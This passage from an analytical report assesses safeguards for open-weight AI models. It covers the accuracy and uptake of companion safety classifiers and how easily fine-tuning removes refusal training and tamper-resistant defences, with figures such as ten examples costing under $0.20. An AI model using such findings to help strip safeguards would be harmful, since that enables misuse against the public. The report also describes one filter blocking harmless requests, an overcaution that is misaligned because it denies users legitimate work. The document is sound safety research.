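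The convening concentrated on accidental harm and on deliberate misuse by people with little skill. François and colleagues argue that debates about open models focus on malicious actors and overlook casual abuse, unsuitable deployments and mistakes by well-meaning developers, which they think account for many of today's most pressing risks. If they are right, a rubric that covers only expert attackers leaves out much of the harm that filters could prevent. But the convening did not set out to show that filters stop skilled attackers, and it included no experiment measuring how much harm open tools prevent.

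Its participants acknowledged that filters at the time covered only some kinds of harm and mostly handled English text in chatbots. Shieldstral has since narrowed one of those gaps by also checking images. François and colleagues warn that filtering suits narrow risks but does little about wider problems, such as military use or harm to people who never use the system themselves. They also cite research that found faulty or discredited methods in many of the AI safety tools catalogued by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. A rater should therefore check that a tool works before giving a developer points for releasing it.

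The convening's map of available filters lists Google's ShieldGemma beside Llama Guard. One of the paper's authors works at Google DeepMind, but the paper does not explain why Google released ShieldGemma or argue that Google should get credit for it. The listing shows that specialists considered it a relevant tool, which is weaker support than OpenAI and Meta offer for their own releases.

### ROOST and tools that people can inspect

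Columbia and Mozilla later launched ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), an American charity that develops and distributes open-source safety software. It also runs a community where people share safety models and compare results. OpenAI worked with ROOST for months on gpt-oss-safeguard and released its teen policies through that community.

Vinay Rao, ROOST's chief technology officer, said in OpenAI's announcement that organisations "deserve to freely study, modify and use critical safety technologies". A practical reason is that some closed services return a verdict without the probability behind it, which François and colleagues say makes some standard accuracy measures impossible to calculate. If a downloadable classifier produces scores, a deployer can try different cut-offs on its own data and see how recall and the false positive rate change.

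Teams can also share the work of testing. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) write in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, on ROOST's blog, that "no single team's testing covers every platform". They recall that in 1996 people in the English town of Scunthorpe could not sign up for AOL, an internet provider, because its profanity filter reacted to four letters in the town's name. A filter that works for one group may fail another in ways its makers never thought to test. To find such failures, ROOST and the company Musubi planned a workshop for 27 October 2026 where people would run their own policies through several open models and compare the verdicts.

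This is a good argument for preferring an open classifier to a secret one of similar quality. It is a weaker argument that publishing a classifier makes a particular open-weight model safer, because the model's deployers may never install the classifier, even if other people inspect and improve it.

Most of these advocates also have a stake in the answer. OpenAI, Meta and Google release such tools and would gain from a rubric that credits them. Mozilla and Columbia coordinated a 2023 open letter that called openness "an antidote not a poison", and later launched an organisation that distributes the tools. But the convening included people from outside the companies that publish classifiers, such as Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, and the proceedings criticise how several AI companies work with the military. The advocates' interests don't make their reasoning wrong, but their enthusiasm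 is poor evidence that deployers use the tools.

### Equal treatment of open and closed developers

Closed models usually come with filters, which leads to an argument about fairness. Suppose two companies have equally capable models with the same refusal training and the same classifier. One keeps both the model and the classifier on its own servers and runs the classifier on every request. The other publishes both. If a rubric gives two points for input and output filters but counts only hosted ones, the first company gets two points and the second gets none.

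The open developer can fairly object that it did the same research as the closed company and that its classifier has the same recall and false positive rate. A deployer who installs it gives users the same protection as the closed company does. If the rubric also deducts points elsewhere because nobody can withdraw published weights, the open developer may lose points twice for one decision.

The reply is that the closed company enforces its filter, while the open developer leaves the choice to each deployer. The closed company's filter covers everyone, so *q* in the earlier formula is 1. If half of the open developer's deployers install the classifier, *q* is 0.5. The classifier then protects only those deployers' users, and the malicious deployers are probably in the other half.

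Hosting also lets the company respond to jailbreaks and abuse. As Transformer concedes, people can jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but their developers can block new methods and ban abusive users. When outside testers found a handful of working jailbreaks for Muse Spark, Meta fixed most of them in Meta AI before launch. The developer of an open-weight model can't block jailbreaks or ban users on downloaded copies.

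This reply justifies a lower score for the released filter, but not a zero if the criterion covers ordinary users. A fair rating scores both companies on how much harm their filters prevent in practice, and those scores can differ. A hosted filter that people can easily get around shouldn't get full marks.

Credit is harder to assign when a hosting company runs the open weights. Mint lists seven API platforms that offer Muse Spark Open, including Groq and Together AI. If one of them ran a released classifier on every request, the platform would deserve the credit for filtering, and the developer would deserve some for publishing a classifier that made filtering easier.

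## How often the tools are used and how much they catch

In the formula from the previous section, (*q* − *p*) × *e* × *H*, the benefit of a free classifier depends on how many more deployers run a filter because of it (*q* − *p*) and how much harm the filter stops (*e*). Developers and outside researchers have published a good deal about accuracy, which affects *e*, but very little about how often deployers use the classifiers.

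### The share of deployments that run a classifier

Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4, OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, and Mistral AI's report on Shieldstral do not give the share of deployments that run a classifier. The test papers discussed below measure only accuracy. A rater should therefore treat both *q* and *p* as unknown.

Researchers could narrow the range by surveying companies that run open-weight models about whether they check prompts, answers or both, which tool they use, and how much of their traffic they check. They would also have to ask what each company would have used without the free tool, because otherwise they could estimate *q* but not *p*. The survey would still miss most people who run models at home.

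The default settings on hosting platforms may matter more than the choices of individual deployers, since one platform can serve thousands of companies. Microsoft's model catalogue lists *Llama Guard 3 8B* as a separate entry, and Hugging Face names Together AI as a company that serves Llama Guard 4. Customers can pick the classifier as they would any other model. Neither listing shows whether the platform also filters the traffic of its main models by default.

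### Download counts

Download counts are the nearest thing to public data on use. In early June 2026, Hugging Face showed 154,991 downloads of Llama Guard 4 in the previous month. The page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* showed 5,595 in late August. The smaller *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* had about 8,200 downloads on its page for LM Studio, a desktop program for running models locally.

Casper and colleagues put the monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b, the main model, at more than 3 million. That is over 500 times the 5,595 downloads of the classifier that OpenAI made from it. But the ratio depends heavily on which count one uses. Shortly after the release in August 2025, someone tracking downloads on Hugging Face counted 430,000 for the main model, which is about 77 times the classifier's figure.

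These counts record requests for a file, so they don't measure how much a classifier is used. A student who reloads a classifier twenty times in an online notebook may add twenty to the count, while a company that downloads it once and filters ten million messages a month on its own servers adds one. Some downloads also come from researchers who are testing classifiers and have no users to protect.

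People can also use a classifier without downloading it. Customers can run one through Together AI without fetching the weights, and Meta has built Llama Guard 4 into its own moderation service. The early tally on Hugging Face also leaves out use of the main models through hosting companies.

The official page undercounts downloads of a main model too, because other people repackage it. In that tally, OpenAI's own copy of gpt-oss-20b had 2.0 million downloads, and three versions from LM Studio's community and a company called Unsloth together had another 1.46 million. Some of the people who downloaded the model had no need of a filter, such as a programmer who uses it to tidy up private code, unlike a company that offers it to teenagers.

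Companies can also use one developer's classifier with another developer's model. A company that runs gpt-oss might filter it with Llama Guard, so even a perfect count of gpt-oss-safeguard users would not give the share of gpt-oss deployments that have a filter.

Llama Guard 4 was downloaded 154,991 times in a month, which shows at least some interest in it. The counts for gpt-oss-safeguard are low enough that a rater shouldn't assume most people who run gpt-oss also run gpt-oss-safeguard, although the smaller version's downloads on Hugging Face could change that conclusion.

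### Obstacles to running a classifier

Some obstacles are small and practical. Anyone downloading Llama Guard 4 from Hugging Face has to give their full legal name, date of birth and organisation and accept Meta's licence. Meta's instructions also tell the deployer to install a preview version of a software library.

Another obstacle is that the software deployers use may not support newer classifiers. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation, its toolkit for connecting guard models to other software supports two sizes of Llama Guard 3 but deliberately leaves out Llama Guard 4. The newer model needs image-processing software that the toolkit doesn't install, and the toolkit's own check accepts only text. A deployer who relies on the toolkit has to stay with the older classifier or write the connection themselves.

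Hardware also affects who can run these tools. OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard-120b fits on one H100, an expensive data-centre processor. The 20-billion-parameter version is much smaller, but it is as large as gpt-oss-20b, so someone running that model at home would need roughly twice the memory to keep both loaded. Shieldstral is easier to fit, since Mistral AI says it runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

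A deployer who installs a classifier may not run it on everything. Ponak and colleagues warn that a model's cost and speed may limit a team to reviewing a fraction of its content, and note that generative models take seconds per check, which is too slow for live chat. If a company checks a fifth of its answers with a classifier that catches 69 per cent of harmful ones, it catches about 14 per cent of all its harmful answers, though it could truthfully report in a survey that it runs a classifier.

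Timing also affects how much a check prevents. OpenAI sometimes runs its internal classifier in the background so that users don't have to wait. If the classifier finds a problem, OpenAI steps in, but the user may have already read the answer by then.

### How testers measure accuracy

Recall and the false positive rate describe how a classifier treats harmful and harmless items respectively. Testers often report a third measure, precision, which is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

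F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier has an F1 of 100 per cent. F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a classifier that flags everything has full recall but usually a poor F1.

Very different tools can have the same F1. A classifier with recall of 90 per cent and precision of 60 per cent has an F1 of 72 per cent, and so does one with recall of 60 per cent and precision of 90 per cent. Given 100 harmful items, the first misses 10 and wrongly flags 60 harmless items, while the second misses 40 and wrongly flags about 7. A suicide-prevention charity might want the first, and a company running a general chatbot might prefer the second.

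### OpenAI's results for gpt-oss-safeguard

In the main test in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, the classifier receives a text and several policies at once. It must decide whether the text breaks each policy, and it scores a point only if every decision matches the reference labels.

| Model | Items with every policy decision correct |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
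| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

A classifier can score 46.3 per cent and still get most individual decisions right. If a model judged each of seven policies correctly 90 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all seven right on about 48 per cent of items. Seven is only an illustration, because OpenAI does not state how many policies it used. The score therefore can't go into the formula as *e*, and a rater can't compare it directly with an F1 score.

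The test is more useful for comparing the models with one another. OpenAI's extra training raised the larger classifier's score almost 14 points above that of ordinary gpt-oss-120b. Both released classifiers also scored higher than gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model, though the smaller one did so by only 0.4 points. The highest score in the test came from a system that OpenAI has not released.

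The extra training made less difference on two public test sets. On a set of moderation examples OpenAI published in 2022, both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 82.9 per cent, compared with 80.4 for gpt-oss-120b and 78.7 for gpt-oss-20b. On ToxicChat, a set of real users' messages to an open-source chatbot, the classifiers scored 79.3 and 79.9 per cent and the ordinary models 76.7 and 75.9. A deployer who already had gpt-oss could have told it to act as a moderator and got most of the accuracy on these sets. This makes the separate release somewhat less valuable, at least for simple policies.

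All of these figures are OpenAI's own. For the 2022 set, the company also instructed the classifier with its internal safety policies, which it has not published in full. A small company that writes its first policy quickly may get worse results from the same classifier.

### Mistral AI's comparison

Mistral AI compared Shieldstral with other companies' classifiers on thirteen sets of text, eleven in English and two multilingual. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* gives the average scores from Mistral's chart. The table below includes these averages and the scores that *Shieldstral* reports for prompts in three languages from the two multilingual sets.

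| Classifier | Average F1 on text | English prompts | Arabic prompts | Indonesian prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral (3 billion parameters) | 84.9% | 91.4% | 77.9% | 55.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 84.9% | 87.7% | 83.9% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 84.0% | 85.6% | 74.6% | 65.1% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Safety-4B (NVIDIA) | 83.3% | 88.7% | 83.1% | 77.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion parameters) | 69.1% | 56.9% | 51.5% | 42.8% |
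| ShieldGemma-9B | 54.7% | 52.0% | 32.3% | 44.7% |

Mistral AI reported all six scores, and it may have been less careful to find the best settings for its competitors' products than for Shieldstral. It kept the test samples out of Shieldstral's training data, so the model could not have gained an advantage by memorizing them. But Mistral AI did train Shieldstral on public safety datasets that resemble the public benchmarks in the test, which may still have helped its score.

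Mistral AI's own experiments show how much a classifier's score can depend on whether the test resembles its training data. A version trained only on public data scored 88.5 per cent on validation examples from Aegis v2, a public dataset. On a set of finer categories that the company had designed separately, the same version scored 61.1 per cent and missed more than half of the violations. Adding synthetic examples fixed most of the problem, and the finished product scored 91.3 per cent on a later test of unfamiliar policies. On that test, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored higher, at 94.1 per cent.

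The gap between the older and newer tools is too large for settings alone to explain. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark paper that covers many of the same classifiers, lists 10,500 training samples for ShieldGemma (2024) and 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard (2025). A rater who gives every released classifier the same points would treat a tool that scores 55 per cent like one that scores 85 per cent.

### Tests by other groups

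*Exstill* (2026) comes from the makers of another competing classifier, Polyglot-DC2-Guard. In their tests on English and five other languages, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard was the strongest model. Polyglot-DC2-Guard scored within a point of it and beat Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on prompts and on answers. In Mistral AI's comparison, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored slightly higher than a larger version of Qwen3Guard.

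The rankings may differ partly because Mistral AI ran OpenAI's classifier at its highest reasoning setting, while *Exstill* used the medium one. The test sets also differed. Llama Guard 4 did poorly in both comparisons, so that result is more credible than the order of the top classifiers.

Testers also have to decide what instructions to give the classifiers. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on another guard model, had to supply its own policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, so its result for the tool partly measures that policy. Testers may also score Llama Guard against a definition of harm that differs from Meta's, and Meta gives this mismatch as its reason for not publishing comparisons with competitors.

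Two papers test the tools on narrower subjects and do not compare them with a general-purpose classifier of their own. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) used small versions of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma to screen high-risk medical queries before they reached a language model. Both blocked more than 98 per cent of the harmful queries. Llama Guard also blocked 6.4 per cent of legitimate clinical questions, while ShieldGemma blocked 1.3 per cent.

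ShieldGemma did far worse in *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), which examined how language models help spread false claims in different countries and languages. A 27-billion-parameter version flagged 6 per cent of misinformation prompts in English, 4 per cent in Arabic and French, 2 per cent in Nepali and none in Igbo. It caught much less than a version of Llama Guard 3 with only 8 billion parameters.

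The two results needn't conflict. A request for dangerous medical advice may fall under a hazard that Google trained ShieldGemma to recognise, while a false political claim may not. Llama Guard 4's default categories include defamation and false information about voting, but not misinformation in general. A deployer worried about false news could install either tool, believe the problem was covered, and have very little protection.

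### Languages other than English

Shieldstral is as good as any classifier in Mistral AI's comparison on English prompts, but its F1 is almost 36 points lower on Indonesian ones, which its overall average doesn't show. A company in Jakarta that chose Shieldstral for its average might do much better with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, whose F1 falls by about 9 points. The company could also use Shieldstral to check the model's answers instead of users' prompts, since it scored 94.1 per cent on Indonesian answers.

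Meta's own figures show a similar weakness. In English, Llama Guard 4 catches 69 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 11 per cent of harmless ones. Across seven other languages, including French, Hindi and Thai, it catches 43 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless ones. Users who write in those languages therefore run into fewer needless blocks but more harmful answers.

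Meta also reports a recall of 41 per cent for conversations with a single image. OpenAI's technical report covers fourteen languages, but it uses general-knowledge questions in a chat setting, which the company says do not directly assess classification against a policy.

### Severe hazards

The averages give little information about the rare hazards that worry governments most. Meta weights thirteen categories equally in its English figures and does not publish the results for each one. Recall on chemical and biological weapons could therefore be well above or well below the 69 per cent average.

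Mistral AI breaks its results down by hazard, and both Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b score above 90 per cent on weapons of mass destruction. But the test is narrower than its name suggests, because the passages resemble Shieldstral's synthetic training data and the classifier only has to tell the target hazard from a neighbouring one, such as conventional weapons. The test measures whether the classifier can sort passages by subject, not whether it would recognise one dangerous step in a long technical discussion that never mentions a weapon.

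A classifier may lack the facts needed to detect some hazards. For example, it can't reliably flag a false election date without information about the correct one. Meta says that judging defamation, intellectual property and election claims can require up-to-date knowledge, and it recommends more complex systems where these risks are serious.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate classifier can be wrong in most of the cases it flags. Suppose a chatbot on an open-weight model gives 10,000 answers in English, of which 100 are harmful, and the deployer checks them with Llama Guard 4. At Meta's published rates, the classifier flags 69 of the harmful answers and misses 31. It also flags 1,089 of the 9,900 harmless answers, or 11 per cent.

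That makes 1,158 flags, of which 69 are correct, so precision is about 6 per cent. A human reviewer would have to read about 17 flagged answers to find one that is harmful.

The result depends on how common harmful answers are. If *r* is recall, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the share of answers that are harmful, then

precision = *r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

| Harmful answers in 10,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
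|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 690 | 990 | 41% |
| 100 | 69 | 1,089 | 6% |
| 10 | 7 | 1,099 | 0.6% |

When refusal training makes the main model give fewer harmful answers, the classifier has less to catch but raises almost as many false alarms, so a larger share of its alarms are false.

Meta's test set must have contained a much larger share of harmful answers than the example does. An F1 of 61 per cent with a recall of 69 per cent implies a precision of about 55 per cent. At a false positive rate of 11 per cent, roughly one answer in six would have to be harmful to produce that precision. This is only an estimate, because Meta averages its figures across categories. The composition of the test set is not public, and NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* lists Meta's data collection and labelling methods as undisclosed.

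The problem is less severe for a classifier with fewer false positives. Half of the flags in the example would be correct if Llama Guard 4's false positive rate fell from 11 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. With the small ShieldGemma's rates from the medical test, a deployer would get 98 correct flags and about 129 false alarms, a precision of 43 per cent. Those rates apply to medical queries and can't be assumed to hold for general conversation.

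### Why a deployer might switch the classifier off

In the example, the classifier withholds about one harmless answer in nine. A student who asks a history question and gets a refusal complains or goes to another website, and the company hears about many of these cases. Users don't thank the company for the 69 harmful answers it blocked, because they may have wanted them. The company may never learn of the 31 that got through.

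Checking prompts as well as answers could block more harmless exchanges. If each check wrongly blocked 11 per cent of them and the two made their mistakes independently, about 21 per cent would be blocked at least once. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, so the figure would be lower.

Users of a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, have complained that its filter catches harmless requests. When the filter catches a request, the request goes to a weaker model. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found that this happened in 8 to 9 per cent of tasks. A medical physicist called the model unusable because his work often involves the word "nuclear", and other users said the filter treated the analysis of MRI scans as bioterrorism. Anthropic later tightened the filter to deal with a safety problem and acknowledged that the tighter version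 blocked harmless coding tasks more often.

Those users could not remove Anthropic's filter, but a company with the same complaints about Llama Guard 4 on its own server could remove it in minutes. The company could also do something milder, such as dropping the hazard category that causes most of the false alarms.

We don't know how often deployers of open-weight models do any of this. The arithmetic gives them a motive, and the Fable 5 case suggests that the irritation is real. A rater who relies on *q* should still ask how many deployers keep the classifier running after the first few months, since a count taken at installation would include those who later stopped using it.

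### Why the rates may change in service

The table above varies only the share of harmful answers, but recall and the false positive rate can also change in real use. A hospital's chatbot discusses overdoses and a security company's discusses malware, so harmless answers there look more like harmful ones than they do in a general test set. The false positive rate could be well above 11 per cent for those chatbots and close to zero on a cooking website.

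Recall depends on the kind of harm. A classifier may catch nearly all the harmful answers on a service where most are crude insults, but do much worse on subtle scams or on slang that appeared after its training. A deployer's main model may also write in a different style from the models whose answers Meta used for testing. Meta tells deployers that their experience may vary.

Deployers can measure the rates on their own traffic, but recall is expensive to measure. Reviewing flagged answers gives precision, but to find what the classifier missed, people have to read a random sample that includes unflagged answers. If 1 per cent of answers are harmful, they must read about 10,000 to find 100 harmful ones, and a recall of 69 per cent estimated from those 100 would still be uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. A large platform can afford this, but the small companies that benefit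 most from a free classifier probably can't, so they are likely to rely on the developer's published figures.

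## Whether safeguards built into the model last longer

A rater who gives five points for refusal training and none for a classifier is assuming that refusal training is harder to remove. Researchers test this by training a model further and then measuring how readily it helps with harmful requests. The results depend heavily on which built-in safeguard they test.

### Refusal training

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. Llama 2, an open-weight model, stopped refusing most harmful requests after training on no more than 100 examples, although its developer had used thousands or more to teach it to refuse. Both models also helped with kinds of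 harm that the new examples did not cover.

Built-in safeguards have not proved much more durable in newer models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) cut gpt-oss-120b's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to close to 0 per cent while keeping its score on a science test. They had OpenAI's training software and assumed an attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing, so their result does not show that removing the safeguards is cheap.

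*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the widest test, tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. Each model received a harmfulness score from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general-knowledge test, because a model that has lost its general abilities is less useful for causing harm. For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. In smaller trials, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.93, so larger models did not seem to resist tampering better.

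Hossain and colleagues tested dozens of settings for each attack and reported the worst result. A persistent attacker could do the same, but someone who gave up after one try might do less damage.

### Ordinary customisation

Many deployers retrain a model for innocent reasons. The company with the homework helper might train its model on worked maths problems so that it explains them better. Qi and colleagues found that training on common, harmless datasets also weakened the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, though less than training on harmful examples did. The company would have little reason to notice, since its model would be better at maths and seem to work normally.

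Later studies found the same problem in other models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 became substantially less safe after ordinary training on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes similar results for several Llama and Mistral models. It also cites a study in which examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats reduced safety the most.

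The size of the loss is harder to estimate. In *TamperBench*, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after harmless training and 0.85 after malicious training. But the researchers again chose the settings that did the most harm, so 0.35 is probably higher than a typical deployer would see.

*DataShield* (2026) suggests that harmless customisation weakens a model's safeguards by making it more willing to do what users ask in general, even though it can still tell when a request is harmful. It also cites studies in which Llama Guard and similar filters failed to pick out the innocent-looking training examples that cause the problem. A deployer that screened its training data with a companion classifier could therefore still end up with a less safe model.

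Some training methods reduce the loss. *RefusalGuard* proposes one that kept much more of the models' safety while they learned maths. But the deployer has to know about such a method and choose to use it, so refusal training depends on the deployer's cooperation during customisation, much as a classifier does.

### Training meant to resist tampering

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen defences designed to survive further training and sorts them into two strategies. The first is meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The second is meant to make the model's general abilities collapse as it learns that behaviour, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

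Defences tend to look stronger in their inventors' tests than in other teams' tests. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes its method, TAR, as the first to withstand the paper's rigorous attacks. Casper and colleagues write that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In other teams' tests, the best defences last for only several hundred steps.

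The gap between 10,000 examples and several hundred steps may be narrower than it looks, because each step updates the model's weights using a small batch of examples. With eight examples in a batch, 10,000 examples would take 1,250 steps, which is still well beyond several hundred.

Part of the problem is that the people who design these safeguards tend to test them against only one fixed attack. Zloczower and colleagues describe an earlier study that retested TAR and another defence. Changing details such as the random starting point or the training data was enough to overturn the original conclusions.

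Some defences also damage the model. In *TamperBench*, TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness score of the Llama 3 chat model by 0.12. But even before any attack, the protected model scored about 0.18 on the general-knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary version. More than two-thirds of that drop came from wrong answers, and the rest came from answers that weren't in the requested format. Few developers would publish a model that performs this much worse.

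Zloczower and colleagues tested whether defences survive an attacker who keeps training the model. They applied six defences to four open-weight models, then trained each protected model on harmful examples for 3,375 steps, once at each of three training speeds. In all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than it started, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the fastest speed, the six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one finished at 0.528.

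"More harmful than it started" is a low bar, and the smallest rise was only 0.02. One defence, called VAA, kept the harmfulness score of a model named Zephyr below 0.07 throughout. But this defence, too, made the model much less capable. Before the attack, Zephyr scored 0.43 on a test of general ability with VAA and 0.66 without it. In some other runs, the attack succeeded but left the model noticeably less capable. The researchers ran each combination only once, so a single good or bad result could be luck.

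Defences work better against weaker attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 steps and very little harmful data, a carefully tuned version of a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength attacks, none of the tuned defences kept the score below 0.82. This kind of training may offer some protection against careless or half-hearted tampering, though it has mostly failed against determined attackers.

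### Removing hazardous material from the training data

To undo data filtering, an attacker has to teach the model material it never learned, which should be harder than undoing refusal training.

In the best-known test, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models had the same design, but some were trained on data without material relevant to biological weapons. The comparison is unusually clean because the data is the main difference between the models.

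The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms from a list that the researchers compiled from about 24,000 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90 per cent of the total, go straight into the training data. A small classifier checks the rest and removes those it flags as hazardous. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms, 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training phase.

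A classifier can thus be part of a built-in safeguard. In this case, the developer runs it once, before training, so a person who downloads the finished model cannot leave out its effect.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with questions on subjects such as virology that stand in for dangerous information. A model could get 46 per cent right on the original multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge showed no decline.

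The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing subject for about 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens of biology text. The models showed substantial resistance throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over other defences. Training on harmless Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

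These figures come from the people who built the filter, and developers' own figures for other defences have often failed to hold up. *TamperBench* did not test this kind of safeguard, so it cannot confirm them. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, which lets other teams try to break them. But the models were small and far less capable than the best open-weight models of their size, and none had been trained to work as a chatbot.

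### What filtering leaves open

A filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested models with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the summaries, but no defence or combination of defences held up against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

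How much this matters depends on what the attacker already has. Someone who can find the right paper could read it without the model. But Casper and colleagues point out that experts search the web better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. They know of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject is worse at finding and using the literature on it.

Filtering also does not work for every kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text did not consistently make a model harder to retrain for harm. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime. If so, it can do little about several hazards on Llama Guard's list, such as hate, and developers would have to rely on refusal training and classifiers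 for those.

### The contrary result on gpt-oss, and later work

OpenAI also reduced the amount of biology in gpt-oss's training data and saw little benefit. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained without the same reduction. After they removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict.

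The two results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets, so a fact that appears in a thousand documents will still appear in about five hundred. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the subject entirely. They also compared models that differed only in their data, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many ways. Casper and colleagues take the gpt-oss result as a sign that the success of filtering depends on how a developer does it.

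A rater can't assume much from a developer's statement that it filtered its data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or whether it worked.

Work from 2026 mostly supports thorough filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For their largest models, this slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters. The factor of 7,000 also applies to the original training and does not estimate how much computing power an attacker would need.

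Results for specialised biological models are less reassuring. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tests whether further training can undo this exclusion. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), training Evo 2 on the missing genomes can improve some of its potentially dangerous abilities. But nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much protection the exclusion originally gave.

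### What each safeguard costs to remove

| Safeguard | What removal takes | After harmless customisation of the main model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier | Nothing, because the deployer can leave it out | The classifier is the same as before |
| Refusal training | Ten examples and under $0.20 in the GPT-3.5 Turbo test by Qi and colleagues | Often weaker |
| Tamper-resistant training | Around several hundred steps in outside tests, according to Casper and colleagues | Varies; circuit breaking failed quickly |
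| Thorough data filtering | More than any other defence tested by O'Brien and colleagues, with substantial resistance up to about 10,000 steps | No change in their test |

Steps are a rough measure, because one team's batch may contain far more text than another's. Dollar costs are easier to compare. The long attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which the filtered models largely withstood, took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, or roughly $100 at an assumed rent of $3 per processor per hour. Casper and colleagues write that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone equipped to run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost.

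The training material may cost more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection of fairly harmless biology papers, whose makers had spent more than $200,000 on it and related tests. To teach a model real weapons work, an attacker would have to find or write the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues think this could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and they say nobody knows how good the material would have to be. An attacker who only removes a model's refusals needs no such material, because the model already has the knowledge.

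These costs also fall only on the first attacker. If one person spends $10,000 restoring a model's missing knowledge and 1,000 people download the result, the cost is $10 per download. A person can avoid refusal training by downloading an abliterated model from Hugging Face, which takes about as much effort as avoiding a classifier.

The evidence therefore supports ranking thorough data filtering well above a companion classifier for protection against deliberate misuse, at least where the danger lies in specialised knowledge. It gives much less reason to rank refusal training far above a companion classifier on durability, though refusal training has the advantage of being present in every official copy of the model.

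### Accidents after customisation

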